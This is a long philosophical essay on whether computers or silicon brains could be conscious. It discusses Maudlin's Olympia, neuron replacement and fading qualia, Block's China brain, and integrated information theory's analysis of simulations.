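Maudlin takes one run and arranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts another one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that both are full or both are empty. A simple arm can now do Klara's work by travelling from left to right, filling some troughs with a hose and knocking out the drain plugs of others. The arm makes all Klara's changes in the right order, but it would move the same way whatever the troughs contained. It is little more than a recording, and a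 computational functionalist will say it has no toothache.

Maudlin then adds the missing responses. Beside each trough he places a copy of Klara, with a block of wood jamming its gears and holding it in the state Klara would have reached by that step. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. A latch holds the float where the water level should be, and opens when the arm arrives. If someone had emptied the 300th trough when it should have been full, the float would drop and pull the block out of the 300th copy. That copy would then finish the run correctly, while another chain stopped the arm. The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, responds to every tape exactly as Klara does, so it runs the same program.

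On the original tape, though, no float moves and every copy stays frozen. The chains lie slack. Maudlin argues that three claims can't then all be true:

- Any system that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache.
- A system that performs only a trivial computation, or none, has no toothache.
- Two systems that go through the same physical activity have the same experiences while they do so.

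Olympia should have the toothache because it runs the program, and the arm without the copies should not, because it performs no real computation. But the physical activity is the same in both cases. Computational functionalists can hardly give up either claim about computation, so they have to reject the claim that the same physical activity must produce the same experience.

Maudlin tries to show that they would then have to accept consequences that are hard to believe. Someone could hang a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy so that it touched nothing but would jam the copy if the copy's block ever came out. Olympia would no longer run the program, so its toothache would have to stop, even though no moving part ever touched a strip. Similarly, if the chains rusted until they were too weak to pull out the blocks, the rust alone would make the toothache disappear on that run.

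He compares this with a pinball table. Removing pins that the ball never comes near doesn't change its path, though it does change where the ball would have gone after a different push. Similarly, suppose a patient's brain is scanned before and after a surgeon cuts one connection. The scans show every neuron firing identically, and the connection carried no signal during either scan. Most researchers would infer that the patient had the same experience both times, but a computational functionalist would have to wonder whether she was conscious at all the second time.

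Maudlin concludes only that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. His argument doesn't assume that troughs and hoses can't feel pain. For all he knows, they can, and the argument leaves open that a brain made of silicon or water pipes would be conscious.

The argument is weaker against powers of thought. Maudlin allows that intelligence depends on dispositions more than a toothache does, but he objects that Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently with the metal strips out and stupidly with them in. Suppose a schoolboy recites an answer he has memorised, while a clever friend waits to take over if the teacher changes the question. Together they can answer anything, and gagging the friend would take that ability away. But the boy gives this answer by rote whether or not the friend is gagged. Likewise, the strips change what Olympia can do, but the arm solves this problem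 by rote either way.

### Deleting one branch at a time

Bishop makes the same point without any backup machinery. Bishop imagines a robot that looks steadily at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Its program copies the fine-grained organisation of a system that has experiences, so Chalmers should agree that the robot sees red. An engineer then deletes the program branches that the robot doesn't take, one by one, until only one fixed sequence of states remains. Bishop thinks it absurd that any of these deletions should end the robot's experience of red, since each removes only something the robot wasn't using. But if the experience never disappears, the final robot sees red too, and so does any rock that Putnam's method can match to the same sequence.

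One could object that the final robot no longer responds to its input. Bishop replies that a fault between the original robot's camera and its image store could leave a red square permanently in the store. The program would still read the same data, so the robot's experience shouldn't change, even though it had stopped responding to what was in front of it.

In a response on his website, Chalmers says the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs and other cognitive states, but the camera fault would not. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states. The blind person doesn't respond to light, but her thoughts still depend on one another in the usual way. Chalmers finds it most plausible that she is conscious and the humanoid isn't.

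Bishop says that neighbouring robots differ only in a sequence of states that never occurs, but each of his deletions also removes a check that does occur. He replaces a step that depends on the input with one that doesn't. The earlier robot checks the colour and continues because it is red, while the later one continues without checking. The engineer could instead keep every check and delete only the instructions for other colours. That robot might crash if someone showed it a blue square, but it would still be checking for red, and it wouldn't be a wind-up toy.

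### Working parts and waiting parts

Several replies to Maudlin depend on a similar difference between a machine's active and idle parts. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does, and that Olympia fails this condition. Klara's next move depends on the water it finds, whereas Olympia's arm would make the same movements until something stopped it. A defender of Maudlin could point out that the water in a full trough holds up the float once the latch opens, which prevents the chain from stopping the arm. But preventing an interruption is not much like determining what the arm does next.

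Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, sums up the puzzle as "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure", where "supervenes on" means roughly "is fixed by". Klein argues that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it, so it needs no extra structure. For example, a transistor that switches on because its input is high would have stayed off if the input had been low. That is a fact about the transistor itself and doesn't require a second, inactive machine. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports a further objection from Klein, that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine whose oracle is the stored output of an earlier computation. Such a machine wouldn't perform the sort of computation that anyone expected to produce experience.

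Kanai and Ma include a similar condition in their account of realisation. Responses that a system never makes count only if the parts that would produce them also help to produce its present state. Cell y in their two-cell machine meets this condition because the machine uses it at every step. The condition excludes the copies of Klara, which are idle, although Kanai and Ma mistakenly describe Olympia's arm as the idle part.

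The condition also seems to exclude any connection in the mathematician's brain that carries no signal during her toothache, including much of what she would use to think about knots. Supporters of integrated information theory would object, since they hold that even silent neurons contribute to experience. But Maudlin's example of the surgeon suggests the exclusion is right. On this view, experience depends on unused abilities only in that each working part must respond to the others, and so would have acted differently if they had. The whole system needn't be able to do much else.

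This view also sensibly implies that the experience could survive clamps that inject no current but not the ordinary replay, even though the brain couldn't have done anything else in either case. In the replay, signals from neighbouring neurons arrive but make no difference. With the idle clamps, the neurons drive one another, and the clamps only stand ready to correct them. Someone who posts a letter has still posted it herself, even if a colleague was waiting to do it in case she forgot. The idle clamps would stop the neurons' dispositions from showing without removing them.

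Chalmers is willing to go further and deny that experience depends on activity alone. He grants that it may be hard to see how sensitivity to inputs that never arrive could affect experience, but he says it is hard to see how any physical property does, so we shouldn't be too surprised if some of the relevant ones are dispositions. Bishop had argued that such a view can't be physicalist, because it lets experience vary with something non-physical. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* rejects this argument, which does look mistaken, since nobody can change what Olympia would do without changing something physical, such as the metal strips. The strips are still a problem for Chalmers, though. On his view, changing them could stop an experience without affecting Olympia's activity, much as a man's death on another continent immediately makes his wife a widow, and we don't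 expect a toothache to stop in that way.

### Counting minds

Idle parts can also seem to create extra minds. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) imagines copying a person, say the mathematician, so that there are two minds leading exactly the same life far apart. He pairs each functional part of the original with the matching part of the duplicate, and treats each pair as one part of a larger system. A pair is in a certain state when both its members are, and is broken if they differ. As long as the two women stay in step, the larger system has the same organisation and history as each of them, so functionalism seems to imply that it is a third mind. Pruss finds this absurd and rejects standard functionalism.

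A functionalist could reply that the pairs aren't real parts, since nothing happens to the larger system when the members of a pair differ. So Pruss adds a man called Black, who watches both women's brains and will blow them up if he ever sees a difference. He never sees one, so he never intervenes. There would now be four minds: the two women's, Black's, and that of the larger system, which Black's plan would have helped to create. If a crowd shared the job, with one watcher for each pair, would the extra mind vanish when one of them fell asleep?

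Kanai and Ma's condition suggests a solution, because Black's readiness to act doesn't help produce either woman's next thought. Similarly, some safety-critical computers run the same program on two processors and shut down if the results differ. If each processor ran a perfect simulation of the mathematician, a circuit that only compared the results wouldn't add another mathematician.

Pruss has a second construction that is harder to dismiss. He starts with an electronic mind, gives every chip an identical twin that shares its connections, and doubles every wire. So far this seems to be one mind with spare parts. He then cuts the soldered joints between the two sets of chips, one at a time, until two complete circuits run side by side and meet only at their connections to the outside world. Pruss argues that functionalists must now count three minds, the two circuits and the whole. Even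 those who count only two can't easily say which cut turned one mind into two. But anyone who thinks that brains produce minds would face the same question if a surgeon could double neurons in the same way.

Pruss concedes that his argument covers only deterministic systems. If a part of the original enters one of two states at random, with even odds, its duplicate will enter the other state half the time. That would break the pair, whereas the original part never breaks. A functionalist could therefore avoid the argument's conclusion by holding that every conscious physical system must contain some randomness, but Pruss sees no reason to think randomness is essential to a mind.

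### A simulation and its recording

Suppose a computer simulates the mathematician's brain through an hour of toothache and stores every state. The next day it loads the stored states in order without calculating any of them. On the third day it runs the simulation again from the same starting point. The simulated mathematician groans at the same moments on all three days, and any proof she finishes on the first day appears again on the other two.

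Someone who interrupts with a question about knots will get an answer only on the first and third days. The simulation has her logical potential, which the recording lacks however good the proof is.

It is less clear whether the recording feels pain. If experience depends only on which states occur and in what order, the recording feels as much pain as the simulation, and the woman's scattered neurons see green. Maudlin's claim about activity doesn't imply this, because copying stored numbers is a different physical process from calculating them. If experience depends on everything the system could do, only the simulation can feel pain, but deleting instructions it never uses might dull that pain. If experience depends on how the working parts affect one another, the recording still feels no pain, and deleting those instructions makes no difference. Maudlin leaves open whether the simulation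 feels pain, since he thinks that depends on the computer's causal structure as well as its program. An ordinary computer is quite unlike Olympia, because the numbers it fetches help determine what it calculates next.

Anyone who wanted to study the hour again without causing more pain would therefore have some reason to replay the recording instead of rerunning the simulation. A programmer might also save time by loading stored values for some neurons and calculating the rest. Each stored value would replace a neuron's response to its neighbours. If pain depends on those responses, it might fade as the programmer replaced more of them, even though the simulated mathematician would complain just as much.

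## Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose surgeons replaced the mathematician's neurons with chips that responded to their neighbours exactly as the old neurons would have, rather than with stored values. After the last operation she would be a functional duplicate of her former self, finishing the same proofs and complaining about the same toothache.

She might still not be a phenomenal duplicate, a system with the same experiences as the original. She might feel nothing, or feel something different and still call it toothache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", and say that hers are absent if she feels nothing and inverted if, for example, red things now give her the experience that blue things used to.

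### A nation in place of a brain

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, argues for absent qualia by imagining a body that looks human but has a crowd of little men in its head. Lights show them the signals from the sense organs, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple job. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they make the body behave as a particular person would.

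Block then replaces the men with the billion people of China. Each person has a two-way radio, and satellites display the letter that was on the card. The nation runs the body for an hour. Functionalism implies that the whole system has the experiences the person would have had, which Block finds absurd.

A lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have experiences either. Block answers that we know brains can have experiences because we have both, but we don't know this about nations. He adds that the system's designers built it to mimic us, so we can explain its screams without supposing that it feels pain. This second answer is weaker, because an artificial heart really pumps even though its designers also built it to mimic something.

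Later writers often describe the people as acting as neurons, but in Block's version each person handles one entry in a table listing what the system does for every combination of state and input. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that a table adequate for a human mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, a crowd too large for anyone to have useful intuitions about. A hundred million on-off parts have about that many combinations. But the reply doesn't work against the neuron version, which needs only about 10^11 people, or roughly twelve times the world's population.

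Block admits that his argument would fail if functionalists could give an independent reason to believe that the nation has experiences, and Chalmers tries to give one.

### Zombies and the laws of nature

Many philosophers find no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, a physical duplicate without experience, or of a functional duplicate without experience. That doesn't mean anyone could build either one. We can also conceive of a stone that rises when released, but the law of gravity rules it out.

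Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, accepts that we can conceive of functional duplicates without experience, but he thinks the laws of nature rule them out. His principle that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences is a claim about those laws. It applies only to systems in corresponding states, so a duplicate that is asleep while the original is awake isn't a counterexample. He leaves open whether experience is itself physical or a further feature of the world that physical organisation reliably produces.

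### Fading qualia

The argument against absent qualia assumes that a silicon duplicate has no experience and tries to derive something unbelievable:

1. Suppose that a conscious person has a silicon functional duplicate with no experience.
2. Then a series of possible cases leads from the person to the duplicate. Each case has a few more chips and a few less neurons than the one before, and the organisation never changes.
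3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
4. It is implausible that it vanishes suddenly.
5. If it fades, somebody in the middle has faint experiences but judges that they are vivid, because his judgements depend on his organisation.
6. It is implausible that a rational, attentive person with nothing wrong with his thinking could be so mistaken about his own experience.
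7. So the silicon duplicate has experiences after all.

Chalmers defends the fourth step by pointing out that, if it were false, surgeons could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single neuron for its chip and back. They could even make the replacement in smaller stages, until the experience depended on a few molecules. He knows of no other law of nature with such a jump.

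For the fifth step, he imagines watching a basketball game with a throbbing headache. A man called Joe, halfway along the series, praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. Joe complains about the noise, which he experiences as a distant rumble, and about a headache that is barely a twinge. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but they then stop noticing things and telling them apart, whereas Joe can still distinguish every shade of red.

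### Dancing qualia

This argument doesn't rule out inverted qualia. If red uniforms looked purple to Joe, he could still be right that the colours were vivid and that he could tell them apart. So Chalmers adds a second argument, which uses a switch.

Suppose the original person sees red where the silicon duplicate sees blue. Surgeons could create a series of brains between the two by replacing 10 per cent of the neurons, then 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps are too few to get from red to blue without a noticeable change, so two neighbouring brains must give noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts. Surgeons could build a silicon copy of that tenth, install it in the first of these two brains as a spare, and add a switch that selects which circuit is in control.

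With each flip of the switch, the patient would see the apple on her desk turn from red to something noticeably bluer, or back again. But her organisation would be the same as without the flip, so she wouldn't exclaim or even lose her train of thought. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible. If it could happen, he adds, it might be happening to all of us now, because the molecules in our brains change constantly while our neurons keep doing the same jobs.

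Chalmers limits the switch to about a tenth of the brain because replacing half of it might create a new person, with no earlier experience to compare. With this limit, several unnoticeable changes could add up to a slight difference between two reds, so the argument doesn't exclude very mild inversions. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers once thought the switch also gave the better argument against absent qualia, but now considers the fading argument stronger.

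The switch may also prove more than Chalmers wants. The rest of the patient's brain responds only to signals from the spare circuit, so it would carry on as before if the spare were a lookup table that sent the same signals. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, uses a version of the argument to defend the view that a brain's inputs and outputs fix its experiences, whatever its internal wiring. Views of this kind imply that even a body run by giant spreadsheets has a mind. Chalmers can reply that some of the patient's judgements may take place inside the tenth of her brain that the table replaces, in which case her organisation has changed and his principle no longer applies.

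### Losing experience without being able to say so

Searle was willing to accept that experience could fade. In a passage from his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, which Chalmers quotes, a patient slowly goes blind as surgeons put in the chips. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but has no control over their own voice and hears it report seeing a red object. The patient understands correctly what they are experiencing but can't report it.

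Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be the new belief that everything has gone dark, or the amazement at hearing the voice. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are amazed. This seems a good reply. Searle could insist that the same neural activity amounts to a different belief once chips replace the surrounding neurons, but he would need to explain how a chip that sends all the usual signals turns the thought "nice game" into horror.

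Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, hold that only living things can be subjects of experience, and they predict something close to Searle's story. They suggest that as the chips go in, the patient's thoughts might feel increasingly mechanical or foreign until only a "speaking automaton" is left. As a partial parallel, they cite the 90 to 98 per cent of amputees who feel a phantom limb, and a prosthesis user who compared wearing an artificial limb to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But that user noticed the strangeness and described it. Losing an arm changes the signals that reach the brain, so Chalmers would expect experience to change too. The parallel would count against him only if someone felt the strangeness while her brain's organisation stayed exactly the same.

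### Whether unchanged judgements are evidence

Joe's judgements stay the same because Chalmers stipulates that Joe's organisation does. They would be the same whether his experience was vivid, faint or missing, so they aren't evidence of what he feels. Chalmers seems to overlook this when he imagines trying the switch on himself. He predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and says this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously, but a sceptic would predict the same report.

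*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) tells the story of a patient who believes in integrated information theory and has his neurons and their connections replaced with digital parts. On the version of the theory the paper considers, his consciousness would dwindle to almost nothing as the parts were replaced. After the operations, he still insists that he is conscious. When he finds out about the digital parts, he has to doubt either the theory or his own consciousness, which is what he feels surest of.

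The fading argument does not require testimony from anyone like this, because it relies on the general claim that rational conscious beings are roughly right about their own experiences when their minds are working properly. But all the evidence for this claim comes from creatures with brains made of neurons. A sceptic who doubts the fully silicon duplicate's judgements can also doubt Joe's, because half of his brain is silicon.

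Some people with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it. Chalmers sets these cases aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question, because Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organisation alone. If Joe's introspection gets everything wrong, it would be natural to call it faulty.

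That objection weakens the argument but does not refute it. The same processes produce the original person's judgements and Joe's. If Joe is wrong, the original person would have made the same judgements however faint his experiences were, so his being right starts to look like luck. A sceptic can accept this, but it is uncomfortable to believe about oneself.

### Neither conscious nor unconscious

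Mogensen suggests a way to avoid both sudden and gradual loss of experience. If having an experience consists in a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and only neural tissue can make up a brain, then as chips replace neurons it becomes unclear whether the mixture still counts as a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point nobody can say whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

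In the same way, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other. In that case, he never has a faint experience that he mistakes for a vivid one, and no stage of the series contains someone who is definitely conscious and badly wrong about his experience.

This reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. Mogensen points out that a sharp boundary is also hard to believe in, because evolution led from single cells to people in small steps. For those who insist on a sharp boundary, he compares experience to a sentence about bright yellow socks, copied out in fainter and fainter pencil. The socks in the sentence stay bright yellow until the sentence can no longer be read. An experience of bright red might similarly stay bright until it stopped.

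The assumption about whole brains is harder to defend. Surgeons could replace all the neurons that deal with vision with chips and leave the rest alone. We might then expect Joe to go on hearing the crowd while being blind without knowing it, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the remaining neurons can't produce the experience of hearing the crowd by themselves. But a patient who lost those visual neurons could presumably still hear. Mogensen could answer that an injured brain settles into a new overall pattern, while the chips keep the old one going. It would still be odd if a patient's hearing were more likely to survive the loss of her visual neurons than their replacement with working chips.

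### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Chalmers gives each chip converters that take in electrical signals and ions and turn the chip's output into signals that neurons can use. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can communicate digitally, so chemical signalling remains only at the edge of the replaced area. If other kinds of brain cell matter to the brain's organisation, the surgeons replace those as well.

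Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, emphasises that electrical signals in the brain are closely tied to chemical ones. When a spike, or nerve impulse, reaches the end of a neuron, it typically makes the cell release a transmitter, whose effects depend on the shapes of particular proteins. Few of the many materials that can carry a voltage can also do this chemistry. In an earlier work, quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Chirimuuta concluded that a perfect input-output match for a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate" of one.

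Chalmers can reply that if no chip can do what a neuron does, no silicon system has a brain's functional organisation, so his principle doesn't apply to silicon. This reply saves the principle but makes it much less useful to anyone who hopes that a computer could be conscious. Block's view conflicts with the principle more directly. As Pelczar explains, Block thinks biology contributes something to experience besides the functions it performs, whereas the philosopher Rosa Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else can perform those functions.

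Lerchner objects that a chip which copies only a neuron's firing pattern leaves out the metabolism of a living cell. He says the loss of experience would be no mystery, because the surgeons would have removed what produces it. But they would remove it one cell at a time, so he still has to explain what the patient feels halfway through. If metabolism affects what neurons do to one another, the chips have to reproduce those effects. If it matters to experience without affecting anything the brain does, Lerchner faces the problem of Joe.

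Campero and colleagues similarly suggest that the importance of processes other than spikes may limit which programs could be conscious without ruling them all out. They also doubt that a perfect silicon duplicate of a whole person is possible, because in air like ours it would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand.

Even if the chips worked, a patient with a head full of them would differ from an ordinary computer running a simulation. Chalmers gets closer to that case by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's jobs and keep written records until one person does everything. He argues that experience would survive if the causal organisation did. It is much less clear that the organisation would survive here than with separate chips, because it is hard to pick out neuron 412 when one person, or one processor, does the work of every neuron.

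### What engineers have replaced

In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas presented a silicon circuit that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reproduces the two recordings at different scales. The same length stands for 1 volt in the circuit and 100 millivolts in the living cell, so the spikes match in shape and timing but not in size. The comparison covers only the response to an electric current, so it doesn't show that the circuit could deal with the chemicals a neuron meets in a brain.

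Researchers can connect a model neuron to living ones with a technique called the dynamic clamp. Thousands of times a second, a computer reads the voltage of a living neuron, calculates the current that a synapse from the model neuron would produce at that moment, and injects it. Researchers have added model neurons to small living circuits, such as those that drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. A model neuron connected this way can respond to what the living cells do, unlike the clamps in the replayed brain.

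In 2020, Keene and colleagues went beyond electrical signals by connecting a device made from organic materials directly to cells that release dopamine. The dopamine produced lasting changes in how well the device conducted electricity, much as activity changes the strength of a living synapse. An artificial part can therefore respond to a brain chemical, which seems difficult given Chirimuuta's objection. The device is still far from replacing a synapse in a working brain, where many transmitters act at once.

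In 2024 Meng and colleagues proposed a device that uses ions to imitate the processing in dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. SpiNNaker2, a large machine built for brain-like computing, is designed to have up to 10 million artificial neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has, but nobody has replaced a zebrafish's neurons with them.

This work gives some support to the idea that artificial parts could do a neuron's job, but it can't show what happens to experience. Crabs can't tell anyone what they feel, and a person whose organisation stayed the same would report the same experiences whether she still had them or not.

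### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it was that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Among the 66 who answered, the median estimate was 90 per cent, the mean was 86.4 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. The median estimate of the likelihood that anyone would ever create such a system was 73 per cent.

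Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, and they cited the gradual replacement of neurons as one reason to think digital minds possible. Their views add little support to that argument, since some of the experts may have been relying on it. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important.

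At least one participant noticed that the question was also ambiguous. "Possible in principle" can mean that the idea contains no contradiction or that the laws of nature allow it. A person who thought conscious computers were conceivable but physically impossible could reasonably have answered either 0 or 100 per cent.

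## Integrated information theory, on which a perfect simulation is not conscious

Integrated information theory implies that flipping a switch in someone's head could change her experience without her noticing, which Chalmers thought incredible. Suppose surgeons have wired the mathematician's chips together just as her neurons were, and have added a switch that moves all the chips' work to one fast processor, which calculates each neuron in turn. On this theory, she might have a vivid toothache before the switch is flipped and almost no experience afterwards, although she would still complain of the pain.

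Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, has developed the theory with colleagues over about two decades. It is more exact than its rivals because in principle it gives a number for any fully described system. Its defenders have calculated that number for a small computer and for the system the computer simulates.

### How the measure works

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from experience rather than from brains. They list five features that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for its subject, is one particular experience, is a unified whole, has definite limits, and has a structure, as when someone sees a bed in a room. They infer that whatever supports an experience must have physical counterparts of these features. Since they equate physical existence with having causes and effects,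 they look for a system that affects itself in a specific way, as a whole, within definite limits and with an inner structure.

The calculation starts from a table of probabilities. To fill it in, an experimenter would put the system's parts into every possible combination of states and record what happened next.

Imagine two signs that show the four seasons in turn. Each has two switches, A and B, and a display that translates their settings into a season.

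| Season | Looped sign: A, B | One-way sign: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Summer | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Autumn | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Winter | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the looped sign, A copies B's last setting and B takes the opposite of A's. In the one-way sign, B flips at every step and A flips whenever B was at 1, so B affects A but A never affects B.

To measure how far a sign's present state determines its next one, let p be the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state. Let q be the average probability of that next state over all possible present states. Then:

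intrinsic information = p × log₂(p / q)

Both signs are fully predictable, so p = 1. Each state follows from only one of the four, so q = 1/4, and both signs score log₂ 4 = 2.

The signs differ in how much they lose when cut in two. A cut replaces the signals that cross it with random noise. Cutting the wire from A to B in the looped sign makes B's next setting random, so the probability of the right next state drops from 1 to 1/2. The sign loses log₂ 2 = 1, and no other cut between the switches causes a smaller loss. In the one-way sign, no wire runs from A to B, so a cut in that direction causes no loss.

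Integrated information, written φs, is what a system loses at its weakest cut. It is above zero for the looped sign and zero for the one-way sign, although both display the same seasons in the same order. The full calculation covers both causes and effects and uses the smaller result.

Most systems contain many overlapping groups of parts with some integrated information. Tononi and his colleagues hold that only the group with the highest φs supports an experience. In one of their examples, three units together score 0.13, two of them score 0.17, and one of those two alone scores 0.06. The pair has the highest score, so the third unit contributes nothing to the experience and counts only as part of the pair's surroundings.

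The last step measures how much structure the winning group has. Each subset of its units may have irreducible causes and effects within the group, and these may overlap with those of other subsets. Adding up the contributions of all these subsets and overlaps gives Φ, or "big phi", which is supposed to be the amount of consciousness. The pattern they form is supposed to be what the experience is like. Φ is measured in "ibits", or intrinsic bits. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain an ibit as a bit weighted by the probability of the relevant transition.

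### Three networks that do the same thing

Albantakis and colleagues apply these steps to three networks of three units each, which differ only in their wiring. All three give the same outputs, and their overall states follow one another in the same pattern. The first two networks both have a φs of 2, but the first has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the second only 3.64 ibits. The third splits into smaller systems, so it has no experience as a whole.

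The first two networks are equally hard to split, but the first has nearly six times as much structure among its subsets. According to the theory, it therefore has nearly six times as much consciousness, and the third network, as a network, has none.

Φ belongs to the physical units because the experimenter manipulates them to fill in the table. In a computer, these units are gates and memory cells, and loading a program changes the settings of some but adds no new ones. *What we are is more than what we do*, a 2021 paper, concludes that a computer would probably divide into many parts whatever software it ran, and that the simulation has no causal structure because it is only virtual. The second claim needs more argument, because the charges that a program puts in memory have real effects. Defenders of the theory have to show that these charges don't bind the machine's parts into a whole.

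The theory does not require neurons, and the same paper accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. Chandaria and colleagues therefore count the theory as functionalist in a wide sense, while *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* calls it a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. Both descriptions are fair, since the theory makes experience depend on how the hardware running the program is wired, not on what it is made of.

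### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested what the theory implies about simulation. They designed a simple computer with 117 units to simulate PQRS, a system of four binary units in which each overall state determines the next. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), by four of the same researchers, also describes the work.

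Four of the computer's registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state. Its program encodes PQRS's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, uses the registers' contents to look up the next state in this table. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of PQRS, but otherwise the two go through the same states for as long as they run.

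PQRS forms a single system with a Φ of 391.25 ibits. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6 ibits. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the computer as just an aggregate of "dust".

The researchers then reprogrammed the computer to simulate another four-unit system, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating each cell from its own value and its neighbours' values. WXYZ had a very different causal structure from PQRS, but the computer kept much the same fragments as before. So on this theory a simulation's experience, if it has any, hardly depends on what it simulates.

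The toy model simulates only four units, far fewer than a brain has, but Marshall and colleagues point out that engineers could extend the same design to simulate any system, however complicated. All the influences in the design pass through a few central components, and these bottlenecks would break up a large computer just as they break up a small one. Analysing the computer at coarser scales didn't change the result, because the groups of components that the theory allows as units don't correspond to the parts of the simulation.

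This argument concerns a type of design, and nobody has calculated φs for a working laptop. The search through possible groups and cuts grows so fast that φs can't be calculated exactly for most large systems, though bottlenecks make the search easier. Findlay and colleagues say, with suitable caution, that a computer could reproduce our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

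Chandaria and colleagues point out that the comparison is limited because PQRS and the computer give the same outputs but run different algorithms. The computer looks up transitions in a stored table, whereas the units of PQRS act on one another. Many functionalists already deny that matching outputs are enough for a mind, so they can accept this result. They do disagree with the more general claim, because the bottlenecks would remain even if the program followed the target unit by unit. The calculation cannot settle that disagreement, since it assumes the theory and works out what follows.

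Of the two machines that simulate a million neurons, the theory implies that the one with a shared processor would have no experience as a whole, while the one with a separate circuit for each neuron might have a great deal. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) wrote that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". They presumably wrote "next to nothing" rather than "nothing" because small fragments can have a Φ slightly above zero. *AI and Consciousness* observes that the theory may attribute consciousness to machines more readily than its best-known rivals do, since it implies that engineers could quite easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. Marshall and colleagues plan to examine brain-like hardware next.

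Everyone in this dispute can accept that a simulated mathematician could prove theorems. Findlay and colleagues grant that a computer might do everything we do, so their conclusion is about the simulated mathematician's experience, not her capacity for logic.

### What experiments could show

Marshall and colleagues argue that the theory explains several facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people don't seem to need it for consciousness. Its circuits are largely separate and one-way, so it should have little integrated information. During some seizures, neurons across much of the brain fire together and the patient loses consciousness. The brain is then highly connected but has few different states available. In dreamless sleep, slow waves interrupt the chains of cause and effect typical of waking.

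The theory also led to a useful clinical test. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. The result distinguishes conscious from unconscious people quite reliably under anaesthesia, in sleep and after brain injuries. This is good evidence that consciousness in humans goes with brain activity that is both varied and integrated, but it is not evidence about computers, because a perfect simulation of a waking brain would give the same complex response to a simulated pulse.

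In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment on behaviour could support the theory's distinctive claim. Their "unfolding argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists find out what people experience from what they say and do.
2. Any network with feedback loops can, for a fixed period, be unfolded into a one-way network that responds identically to every input.
3. The theory implies that the one-way network has no experience as a whole.
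4. But the one-way network would give the same reports as the original.
5. So if reports are good evidence, the theory is false, and if they are not, nobody can test it.

The one-way version of Kanai and Ma's two-cell machine is a small example of unfolding. A brain would be harder to unfold. If its neurons updated once a millisecond, unfolding an hour of activity would require 3.6 million copies of each neuron. But the argument requires only that such a network be possible in principle.

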